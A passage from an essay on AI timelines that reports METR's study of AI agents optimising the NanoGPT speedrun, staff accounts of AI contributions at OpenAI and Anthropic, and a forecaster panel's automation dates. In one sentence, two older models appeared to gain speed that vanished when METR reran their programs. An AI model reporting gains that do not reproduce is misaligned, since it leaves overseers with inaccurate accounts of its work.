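If the gap is a missing discovery, agents' ability to find new methods matters more than how fast they write code. Agents are extremely good at some tasks with a clear measure of success. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed of the code in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

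Gains are much smaller when people have already worked hard on a problem. METR showed this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. They mostly borrowed known techniques at first and later invented more of their own.

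METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that each further 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let them run for up to five days, at a cost of up to $10,000 each, including chips. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs.

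METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people only on smaller budgets. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with about $250,000 worth of human work on the contest so far. These figures depend heavily on how much people must spend to make a given improvement. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

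The kind of improvement the agents found is more informative than the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which only changed the settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models, but would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. One idea was a better way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. People's contributions more often changed the network's design or the underlying system. METR found that an original idea took people about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a borrowed one, so agents that mainly tune settings leave people the part of the work that takes the most effort.

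The study could understate or overstate how well agents can improve algorithms. Agents had already contributed to the starting record, which left them fewer easy improvements, and they spent most of their budgets on inefficient experiments. METR also tested agents working alone, and a person and an agent together might do much better. Companies now have stronger models than the ones in the study. But a contest with a clear score and two-minute training runs is much easier to automate than a search for a way to make a model learn for months without forgetting.

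More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the pre-training team credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with AI helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, team members described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety monitoring teams credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

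The division of labour at Anthropic seems similar. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. None of the tasks ran entirely without people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

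AI can still speed up a discovery even if a person has to come up with the idea. If researchers spend most of their time on approaches that fail, as the NanoGPT contestants did, an agent that tests ten ideas in the time it would otherwise take to test one makes them likelier to find a good one soon. This helps most when a small experiment can show whether an idea works. It helps much less if a new learning method looks unimpressive until someone spends a lot of money training it, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like algorithm.

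### A panel with later dates

Forecasters outside the companies expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform very good professionals, those better than 90% of their peers, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050. On the same assumption, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the superforecasters' median as 2047. They put the probability that it happens at all at 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

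The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' dates leave about 19 years between AI doing a day's programming and AI doing the full range of office work. That is a long time if the remaining jobs only need more of the current kind of training, but it makes more sense if some of them need months of learning on the job, or if the last few occupations take much longer than the rest.

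The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But neither event tested whether AI can learn an unfamiliar job. The panel's milestone is also stricter than the one in Davidson's model, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it, so 2047 and Crox's 2030 are dates for slightly different milestones.
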